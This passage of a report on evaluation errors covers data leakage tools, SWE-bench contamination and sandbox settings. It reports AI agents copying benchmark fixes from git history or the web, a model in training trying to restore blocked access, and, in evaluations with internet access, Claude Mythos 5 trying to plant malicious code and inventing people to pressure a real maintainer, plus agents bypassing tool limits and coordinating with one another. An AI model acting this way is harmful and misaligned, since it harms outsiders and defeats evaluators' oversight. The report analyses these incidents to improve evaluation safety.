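The scoring step can mislead in agent benchmarks too. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that in each SWE-bench Verified task, the model must repair a bug in a real project, given the code and a bug report. The benchmark then runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked project maintainers to review repairs by five models along with the original human repairs. The maintainers would not have merged many of the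 model repairs that passed the tests. Running the tests correctly can't reveal this problem, because they check only what the test writers thought to include.

### Answers learned in training

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs that people had already fixed in 12 public projects. The fixes are on the web, so a model can see them in training or find them during the test. These two forms of contamination need different remedies.

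*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) tested whether models had seen benchmark tasks before by asking them which files a repair would change. The models received so little information that the question should have been impossible to answer. They were still six times better at it on SWE-bench Verified than on other benchmarks, which suggests that they had seen many of the tasks before. Some of the advantage may instead come from familiarity with the projects, since a model that has read a project's code and discussions could guess where a bug lies without having seen the repair.

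A harness can do little about this because it tests a finished model, often through a company's online service, and cannot remove what the model has learned. The harness's developers can offer newer or private tasks and show each task's date beside the model's training cut-off.

By February 2026, OpenAI no longer considered SWE-bench Verified a useful measure. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), this was because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs. An earlier Epoch AI page had called the benchmark's error rate relatively low. Together, OpenAI's audit and METR's review show that the tests reject some correct repairs and accept some that maintainers would refuse.

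### Answers found during the test

In September 2025, users of SWE-bench discovered that some test environments contained the answers. Each environment holds a copy of a project as it was before the bug was fixed. Copying a project with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, normally includes its history on every branch. SWE-bench's developers had tried to remove everything later than the bug report, but some of it remained. A few agents searched these later changes, found the fix and copied it.

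The developers issued new environments without the later changes. They said the problem had affected a tiny fraction of runs, mainly by recent models, but their first search of old runs was quick and they had no automatic way to check the rest.

People use SWE-bench scores to predict how well an agent will repair new bugs, for which no repair exists yet, so giving the agent access to the later history is data leakage. Some programmers objected that a good engineer would also look for an existing repair. They are right about bugs that someone has already fixed elsewhere. As with random splits of patients' records, whether the access is sound depends on the claim being made.

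Removing the later history blocks only one of the ways a model can find the existing fix. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, examined how Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max solved tasks of this type. The model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word in 57% of the runs, and found it in the project's history in another 9%.

These figures don't show how far the scores were inflated, because the model might have solved many of the same tasks unaided. Measuring the inflation would require comparing results on the same tasks with and without access to the repairs. Still, a score based largely on copied repairs is weak evidence of how well the model would fix new bugs.

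Cursor also describes a subtler clue. One task concerned a 2019 bug in jq, a small program for processing data, but the environment's builders had installed a version released after the fix. An agent that tried to reproduce the bug with the installed version could therefore learn that someone had already fixed it. Most setup scripts install a recent version unless someone specifies an older one.

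Superconductor, which runs coding agents, found 12 runs in which agents had looked for the reference solution on GitHub. Ten used Grok 4.5 and two used Cursor's Composer 2.5. The company now deletes from the project's history everything the starting version doesn't depend on and blocks direct web access during the test. Agents can still consult earlier changes, as a human engineer would.

Blocks of this kind may need repeated repair, because one that stops one generation of models may fail with the next, even if nobody changes the settings. The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open coding model, removed links to the online copies of projects before training it on repair tasks. Late in training, the model began trying to restore those links or to download the history in other ways. Training rewarded the model for passing the tests, which reinforced any method that worked.

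### Which errors a setting could have stopped

The tool's share of the blame differs widely between these problems.

| Problem | Could a setting have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| MMLU scores from different scoring rules | Yes, if everyone used one harness version and stated it |
| Missing or wrong chat template | Usually, if the harness read the template from the model's files |
| Repairs in the project's later history | Yes, when the benchmark's developers built the environment |
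| Repairs found on the web | Yes, by blocking or limiting access |
| Repairs learned in training | No |
| Tests that misjudge repairs | No, someone has to write better tests |

A realistic repair task never requires changes from the future, so they can be deleted from the history without loss. Agents often do need the web, though, to read documentation or install software, so cutting it off reduces contamination but makes the test less like the work the agent will do. An evaluator who leaves it on has to accept some contamination or restrict which sites the agent can reach.

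### When test access reaches real people

The same access setting determines whether an agent can affect anyone outside the test. Several evaluations in 2026 affected real systems, and the evaluators had meant to allow the connection in only some of them.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

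In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, though it acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic through general monitoring and stopped all the runs within an hour.

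Without open access, none of the 19 actions could have reached outsiders. But access alone doesn't explain what the model did, since nobody had told it to deceive anyone and most runs with the same access stayed within bounds. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. AISI also found that some prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. These errors may have encouraged the behaviour, but they can't fully explain it, because the model also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions.

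The rates of nine in 43 and one in 35 are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Internet access therefore made the measurement less valid as well as less safe, since a later agent's success or misconduct could depend on an earlier one's.

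Open internet access had been AISI's standard practice for cyber tests. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgment soon enough. Like the forecasting code that kept discarding the last batch, the setting stayed in place after the situation it was chosen for had changed. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

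In other cases, the evaluators had not meant to connect the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but an outside evaluation partner had left the connection open through a configuration error. A model that relied on the instructions had some reason to treat what it found as part of the exercise. These incidents are therefore weaker evidence than AISI's about the models' intentions, but stronger evidence about the tools, because there was no check that the written description of the environment matched its actual settings.

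Finding out what had happened was also hard. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 run records and found three incidents. It had missed a group of runs that also had internet access, and one of those runs contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access restriction, and bypassed limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and notified the agencies. According to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026), it then halted live internet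 access for its internal evaluations.

The limits on the fetch tool show why an access setting has to cover the whole environment. A restriction inside one tool applies only to that tool, and an agent can still get around it by taking another route or using the same tool in an unusual way. Coding agents exposed the same weakness when they looked online for fixes that the benchmark's developers had deleted from the local history.

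Turning off the internet protects outsiders but doesn't improve the model's behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed AISI's exercise in a simulation to study the behaviour safely. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

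In a simulation, the model's conclusion that nobody is real happens to be true, which makes the results harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still count such attacks as important evidence of a failure. The July test supports this recommendation, because the model reasoned the same way there even though the maintainer was a real person.

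## Safeguards built into the tools

Developers who know that users often make a certain mistake can explain it in the documentation, warn users who make it, offer a safer way to do the same job, or prevent the function from running. The later options depend less on the user's memory and attention, but they leave the user less freedom.

### Checklists and warnings

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed model info sheets alongside their survey, for researchers to argue in writing that their results contain no leakage. They have to explain how they kept the training and test data apart, why each feature is legitimate, and why the test data match the scientific claim. REFORMS, a checklist that Kapoor and 18 other researchers published in 2024, has 32 questions covering a whole study.

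Written questions can catch errors that software can't detect, such as using a prescription for blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure. But a researcher who doesn't know about a leak will answer in good faith that there is none, and readers can rarely check the answer without the code.

It is too early to say that the REFORMS checklist has failed. Roth argues that checklists already have, because results affected by data leakage still ended up in reviews of brain-imaging research. But the review he cites appeared in 2025, a year after REFORMS, so researchers had probably finished most of the studies in it before the checklist existed.

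An editor extension can warn researchers while their code is still easy to change. *LeakageDetector 2.0* describes a Visual Studio Code extension that runs Yang and colleagues' analysis on a notebook, highlights preprocessing, overlap and multi-test leakage, and suggests corrections. The user has to start the analysis, so the extension mainly helps people who already think about leakage.

For overlap leakage, the extension replaces the full dataset in the call to `fit` with the training rows. For preprocessing leakage, it moves the split above the preprocessing. Rearranging the code cannot fix multi-test leakage, because the researcher needs rows that were not used to choose the model. The extension therefore inserts a placeholder call, `load_test_data()`, and the researcher has to supply the data.

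The corrections need checking too. In the paper's example of repaired preprocessing, the code assigns the outputs of `train_test_split` in the wrong order, so the variable for the training labels receives the test features. In its multi-test example, the code transforms the new test features but then scores the model on the untransformed ones. These mistakes may be in the paper rather than the extension, and both would probably crash the program, which is better than producing a wrong score.

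### Safe paths that users can leave

Besides keeping test rows out of the preprocessing calculations, a scikit-learn pipeline gives them the same preprocessing as the training rows. In an example from scikit-learn's user guide, a model trained on scaled data had a mean squared error of 62.8 on unscaled test data and 0.90 on scaled test data. A pipeline stores the scaling with the model, so the user can't forget to scale the test data. Users can still leave steps outside the pipeline, though, and Yang and colleagues often found that they had.

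The tidymodels packages for R offer similar protection. The user writes the preprocessing steps as a recipe, combines the recipe with a model in a workflow, and passes the workflow to a function that refits both in every round of cross-validation. Another function, `last_fit()`, trains the chosen model and scores it on the test data. Roth considers tidymodels the closest existing framework to his own, but notes that users can score more models on the same test data without getting an error. *fastml* (Korkmaz, Goksuluk and Karaismailoglu, 2026) adds that users can still preprocess the whole dataset before calling these functions.

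### One final test per holdout

Roth's package, `ml`, makes the safe order compulsory for anyone who uses its functions. It has eight operations, and most of them check where their data came from before they run. This program follows the rules:

```python
s = ml.split(df, target="ill", seed=1)
for algo in ["logistic", "rf"]:
    m = ml.fit(s.train, "ill", algorithm=algo, seed=1)
    print(algo, ml.evaluate(m, s.valid)["roc_auc"])

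best = ml.fit(s.dev, "ill", algorithm="rf", seed=1)
result = ml.assess(best, test=s.test)
```

1. `split` divides the table into training, validation and test rows. It computes a fingerprint from the contents of each part and records it in a registry, together with the part's role. The package can therefore still recognise the data if another library strips the labels off the table.
2. `fit` looks up the fingerprint and accepts training or validation rows, but not test rows or unregistered data. It also does the preprocessing. In cross-validation, it repeats the preprocessing for each fold.
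3. `evaluate` scores a model on validation rows. The researcher can call it any number of times. The package counts the calls as a sign of how much choosing has gone on, but never blocks them.
4. Having chosen the random forest ("rf"), the researcher retrains it on `s.dev`, which combines the training and validation rows. `assess` then scores it on the test rows and marks them as used.

Suppose the researcher now adds four more lines, where `other` is a different trained model:

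```python
ml.assess(other, test=s.test)         # error: test rows already used
ml.evaluate(best, s.test)             # error: only assess may score test rows
ml.fit(s.test, "ill", algorithm="rf") # error: test rows can't train a model
ml.prepare(df, target="ill")          # error: preprocessing before the split
```

Each call fails before it produces a number. The first fails even though `other` is a new model, because the registry records which test rows the researcher has used with any model.

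A user can turn off all the checks with `config(guards="off")`. Roth compares this to `unsafe` blocks in the programming language Rust, which let programmers break the language's safety rules but leave a visible mark in the code.

### Leaks that pass Roth's checks

`split` accepts any table, so the package can't detect a leak already in the table. If a researcher uses scikit-learn to pick the best 25 of the 10,000 random columns in the coin-flip program and then calls `ml.split`, every later check will succeed, and the accuracy will again be well above chance. Oversampling before the split would also pass these checks.

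Roth says that his package rejects workflows that select features before splitting the data. It does so if the researcher passes the selected columns straight to `fit`, which refuses unregistered data. But if the researcher splits the selected columns first, the split registers them and `fit` accepts them. Roth concedes elsewhere that the package silently allows features that a user derives from the outcome before the split.

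Users can also get around the limit of one final test by splitting the data again. The registry lasts for one session, so restarting the program clears it. Even within a session, calling `split` with a new seed creates a test set that the registry treats as unused. A loop that splits, trains and assesses with ten seeds and keeps the best score would pass every check, even though reporting the best of ten seeds inflated results more than any other error in Roth's main comparison.

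The researcher has also already used the rows in the second test set. If each test set is a fifth of the data, about four-fifths of those rows were training or validation rows the first time, so they may already have influenced the choice of features or settings.

The session limit matters most for AI agents, which may start a fresh session for each step of a project. Roth leaves building a registry that persists between sessions to future work. He also admits that tables with some column types, such as lists, bypass the fingerprinting without a warning.

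The guarantee covers only scores from `assess`. After training `best` on `s.dev`, a user can call `ml.evaluate(best, s.valid)` and get a score on rows the model trained on. Roth allows scoring on training rows because comparing the two kinds of score helps researchers diagnose overfitting. Readers of a paper that used the package therefore need to know which function produced the published score.

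### Two R packages for guarded analysis

The fastml package combines splitting, preprocessing, training and scoring in one call. In its guarded mode, it recomputes the preprocessing in every fold. It stops with an error if the user supplies a cross-validation plan that holds out no rows, or a recipe that appears to use data from outside the call. If the user asks for time-ordered validation but doesn't supply the order, it only warns them.

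The tool's summary ranks the models by cross-validation score, then lists every model's test score with a note that test scores are for reporting only. A user who ignores the note and picks the model with the best test score commits multi-test leakage, which Roth's package would block.

Korkmaz and colleagues support the guarded mode with a simulation that is less convincing than it looks. They generated data from ten sites, each with its own offset added to a measurement, and tested a random forest on one site at a time. The average AUC was 0.81 when they standardised the measurement within each site before cross-validation, and 0.65 with the guarded workflow. They attribute the gap to leakage.

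But the guarded workflow standardised all the sites together, which leaves the offsets in place and makes no difference to a random forest. The two workflows therefore differed in what the scaling did as well as when it happened. Given how Korkmaz and colleagues generated the outcomes, a model that used the true signal would score about 0.86, so 0.81 is possible. A hospital with a batch of 100 new patients could standardise their measurements in the same way without using any outcomes. The 0.81 would be misleading for a doctor with only one new patient, because one patient's measurements can't be standardised this way.

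*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a companion package that addresses split mismatch more directly. Users must specify how to split the data, either by time or by keeping each subject, batch or study together. After training, the package checks for signs of leakage, including near-identical samples and features that predict the outcome suspiciously well.

Korkmaz tried it on 2,015 ovarian-cancer samples from 14 studies, predicting survival from the activity of 2,000 genes. He added leaky features, including one that was the outcome plus random noise. The scan that checks features one at a time missed that leak, giving the feature a score of 0.54, well below the alarm threshold of 0.9. A scan of all the features together gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.27 for the clean data. However, genuine signal can also set off the joint scan. In a simulation with real signal, it raised the alarm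 in every condition, including the one without a leak.

The package also found 21,435 pairs of near-identical samples on opposite sides of a split, even when Korkmaz held out one study at a time. He argues that these pairs did not inflate the score, because samples from the same study stay together. But a pair on opposite sides must come from two different studies, so keeping studies together does not keep such pairs from being split. It is unclear how many of the pairs come from the same patient, since different patients can have similar gene activity. Korkmaz rightly warns that the package can't prove there is no leakage.

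### Rationing access to the test data

Allowing only one final test is impractical for a competition with thousands of entries or a research group that wants to use the same test data for years. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets researchers reuse test data but limits what they learn from it each time.

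Researchers can see the training data but not the test data. To check a model, they submit it to the program, which scores it on both.

- If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, the program returns the training score. The researchers learn only that the test score is close to it.
- If the scores differ by more, the program returns the test score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget is used up, it stops answering.

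The program also adds noise to the threshold, which makes it harder to work out a test score by submitting many slightly different models.

Dwork and colleagues tested this on random numbers with random labels, using 10,000 columns and 10,000 rows each for training and testing. A simulated researcher kept the columns whose correlation with the labels had the same sign in both sets and was at least 0.01 in size. About 500 columns pass that filter by luck. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the test labels, but a model that lets all 500 vote adds up their lucky correlations:

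apparent accuracy ≈ Φ(500 × 0.015 / √500) ≈ 0.63

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. In the experiment, the measured accuracy was just over 63%, although no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. When the simulated researcher used the test data only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was within about 0.04 of the truth. In a second experiment, where 20 of the columns carried real information, the researcher could still find a good model.

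The mathematical guarantee requires a very large test set. By the proof's formula, answering 1,000 questions to within 0.05, with a budget of ten and a 5% risk of failure, takes about 70 million test rows. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings in their experiment and note that the values in the proof are not intended for direct use. Far fewer rows may be enough in practice, but the guarantee would not cover a study of 300 patients.

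Thresholdout also needs someone other than the researchers to hold the test data, so it suits competitions and public benchmarks better than a scientist who has the whole dataset on a laptop.

The table shows how each tool handles the four kinds of leakage.

| Tool | Preprocessing | Overlap | Multi-test | Split mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LeakageDetector 2.0* | Warns | Warns | Warns | – |
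| scikit-learn pipeline | Prevents it for steps inside the pipeline | – | – | – |
| fastml | Prevents it for steps inside the call | Stops if no rows are held out | Advises against it | Offers grouped and time-ordered validation |
| bioLeak | Prevents it for steps inside the package | Looks for near-duplicates | Offers tuning within the training rows | Makes the user choose what to keep together |
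| Roth's `ml` | Refuses to preprocess before the split | Refuses to train on test rows | Refuses a second final test | Offers grouped and time-ordered splits |
| Thresholdout | – | – | Rations access | – |

### Logs and isolation in AI evaluations

Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for evaluating language models and agents. Its 2025 releases log every run by default, including the prompts, the model's answers, the settings and the version of Inspect. The built-in scorers usually report a standard error too. But by default, Inspect asks each question only once and sets no seed, so users have to choose to measure how much a model's answers to the same question vary.

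According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect's standard tools for running shell commands, running Python code and editing files require a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the agent's actions. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* describes two built-in types. The `docker` type runs commands in a container with its own file system. The `local` type uses the same file system as the evaluation, so a careless user can meet the requirement without isolating anything. UK AISI advises using `local` only if the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox.

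A sandbox that protects the computer may still let the model reach the internet. UK AISI treats these separately, classifying isolation by the tools the model can use, its ability to escape to the host system, and its access to networks. Docker containers can normally reach the internet. If a task has no Docker configuration, Inspect's 2025 releases generate one with networking turned off, but a configuration supplied with the task has to include that setting. Such a default would not have prevented the institute's July 2026 incident, because staff had deliberately turned internet access on.

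Hawk, METR's system for running Inspect evaluations, is stricter. According to METR's documentation, the sandbox blocks outgoing connections by default and holds no credentials for the model. A separate, trusted process makes all the calls to the model. Evaluators can allow access to named sites or to the whole internet, but they have to specify this in the settings.

According to METR, Hawk also rejects a configuration file that gives one service in an environment network access but doesn't specify a setting for another. The evaluator has to choose the setting instead of relying on a default.

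Network settings can protect outsiders and also the validity of a test. A hidden test set or a scoring program may run as a service next to the agent, and the evaluator has to disconnect that service explicitly to keep it out of the agent's reach. Otherwise, the agent may be able to find the answers during the test.

### Restricted model loading in PyTorch

In January 2025, PyTorch 2.6 made `weights_only=True` the default for `torch.load`. This setting limits loading to arrays of numbers, basic Python types and a list of approved classes. PyTorch normally saves models in Python's pickle format, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run when the file is loaded. Under the old default, a researcher who loaded a stranger's model could therefore run the stranger's code without knowing it, unless they had turned on the setting themselves.

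Some older files stopped loading as a result, because they contained whole model objects or extra items such as training settings. Users can approve the classes that a file needs, save the model again in a simpler form, or turn the restriction off with `weights_only=False`. The last option takes the least effort, but anyone who includes it in a tutorial passes the old risk on to readers.

In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that in versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run code even with the strict setting, `weights_only=True`. Version 2.6 had already fixed the flaw, but users of earlier versions who chose the safer option had less protection than they thought. Restricted loading also doesn't protect against a model that someone has trained to misbehave.

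### The costs of stronger safeguards

A safeguard may make people less careful about errors it doesn't cover. When a user preprocesses data within bioLeak, its audit prints "OK: guarded preprocessing". This message applies only to what the package did, so the user could see it even if another laboratory had already normalised all the samples together.

Strict rules also exclude some legitimate work. Roth's package supports only supervised learning on a table that is complete at the time of the split, so it can't handle data that arrive continuously or models that learn without labels. Small datasets are also a problem because the package splits them three ways. Roth considers the split meaningless below about 30 rows and the full set of operations feasible only from about 200. Even 200 rows may be too few when one outcome is rare. In the public dataset on premature birth, 38 of 300 pregnancies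 ended early, so a test set with a fifth of the recordings would include about eight from those pregnancies.

Slower runs are a smaller problem, at least for tabular data. Korkmaz and colleagues report that fastml took 1.6 minutes on one processor core to tune and compare three models on data from about 8,500 people. Some audits are much slower. One bioLeak check shuffles the labels many times and, in its most reliable form, retrains the model after each shuffle. Korkmaz estimated that this retraining would have lengthened his main simulation from 75 minutes to over 100 hours. He used a faster version, which gave false alarms in 6% to 10.5% of cases instead of the intended 5%.

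A convenient tool can also spread one bad choice to all its users. For example, `fastml(data = iris, label = "Species")` runs a complete analysis with ordinary cross-validation. If the data contained repeated measurements of the same patients, an equally short call could put one patient's rows in both the training and test data, because the user has to request grouping and name the column that identifies patients. Researchers who wrote their own scripts would at least make different mistakes. But developers can fix a shared default in one release, which they can't do for thousands of separate scripts.

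### Do guards reduce users' errors?

None of the papers on these leakage tools measures whether people make fewer errors with them. *LeakageDetector 2.0* reports a test on 31 files and feedback from three student volunteers, who said they were very satisfied. Korkmaz and colleagues compare a short fastml program with a longer tidymodels program that gives the same scores, but they wrote both themselves. They argue that fewer steps mean fewer chances to make a mistake, which is plausible but untested.

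Roth says the central open question about his package is whether its checks reduce leakage in practice, and he leaves it to a future study. If they don't, he writes, the system is correct but "practically inert". He proposes assigning some students to his package and others to scikit-learn, then using an automatic checker to count the leaks in their code. He calculates that 25 students per group would be enough to detect a large effect.

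Twenty-five students per group may be too few. Suppose the study measures whether each student's program contains a leak, and 40% of the scikit-learn programs do, the same rate as in the notebooks that Yang and colleagues read by hand. With 25 students per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 8%. To have the same chance of detecting a fall to 20%, which would still be a very useful improvement, it would need about 80 students per group.

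If the researchers measure the outcome with a checker that uses the same definitions as the package, the package will do well by design. It would be better to compare the score each student reports with the model's score on data the students never receive. This would reveal leaks that Roth's checks miss, such as feature selection before the split. The researchers should also record how many students turn the checks off, split the data again or fail to finish.

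Researchers could use PyTorch's loading change to study workarounds without recruiting participants. They could take public projects that failed to load a file after the upgrade and count how many approved specific classes and how many added `weights_only=False`. The count would show how often programmers respond to a blocked load by turning off the check, though it would not help much in measuring leakage.
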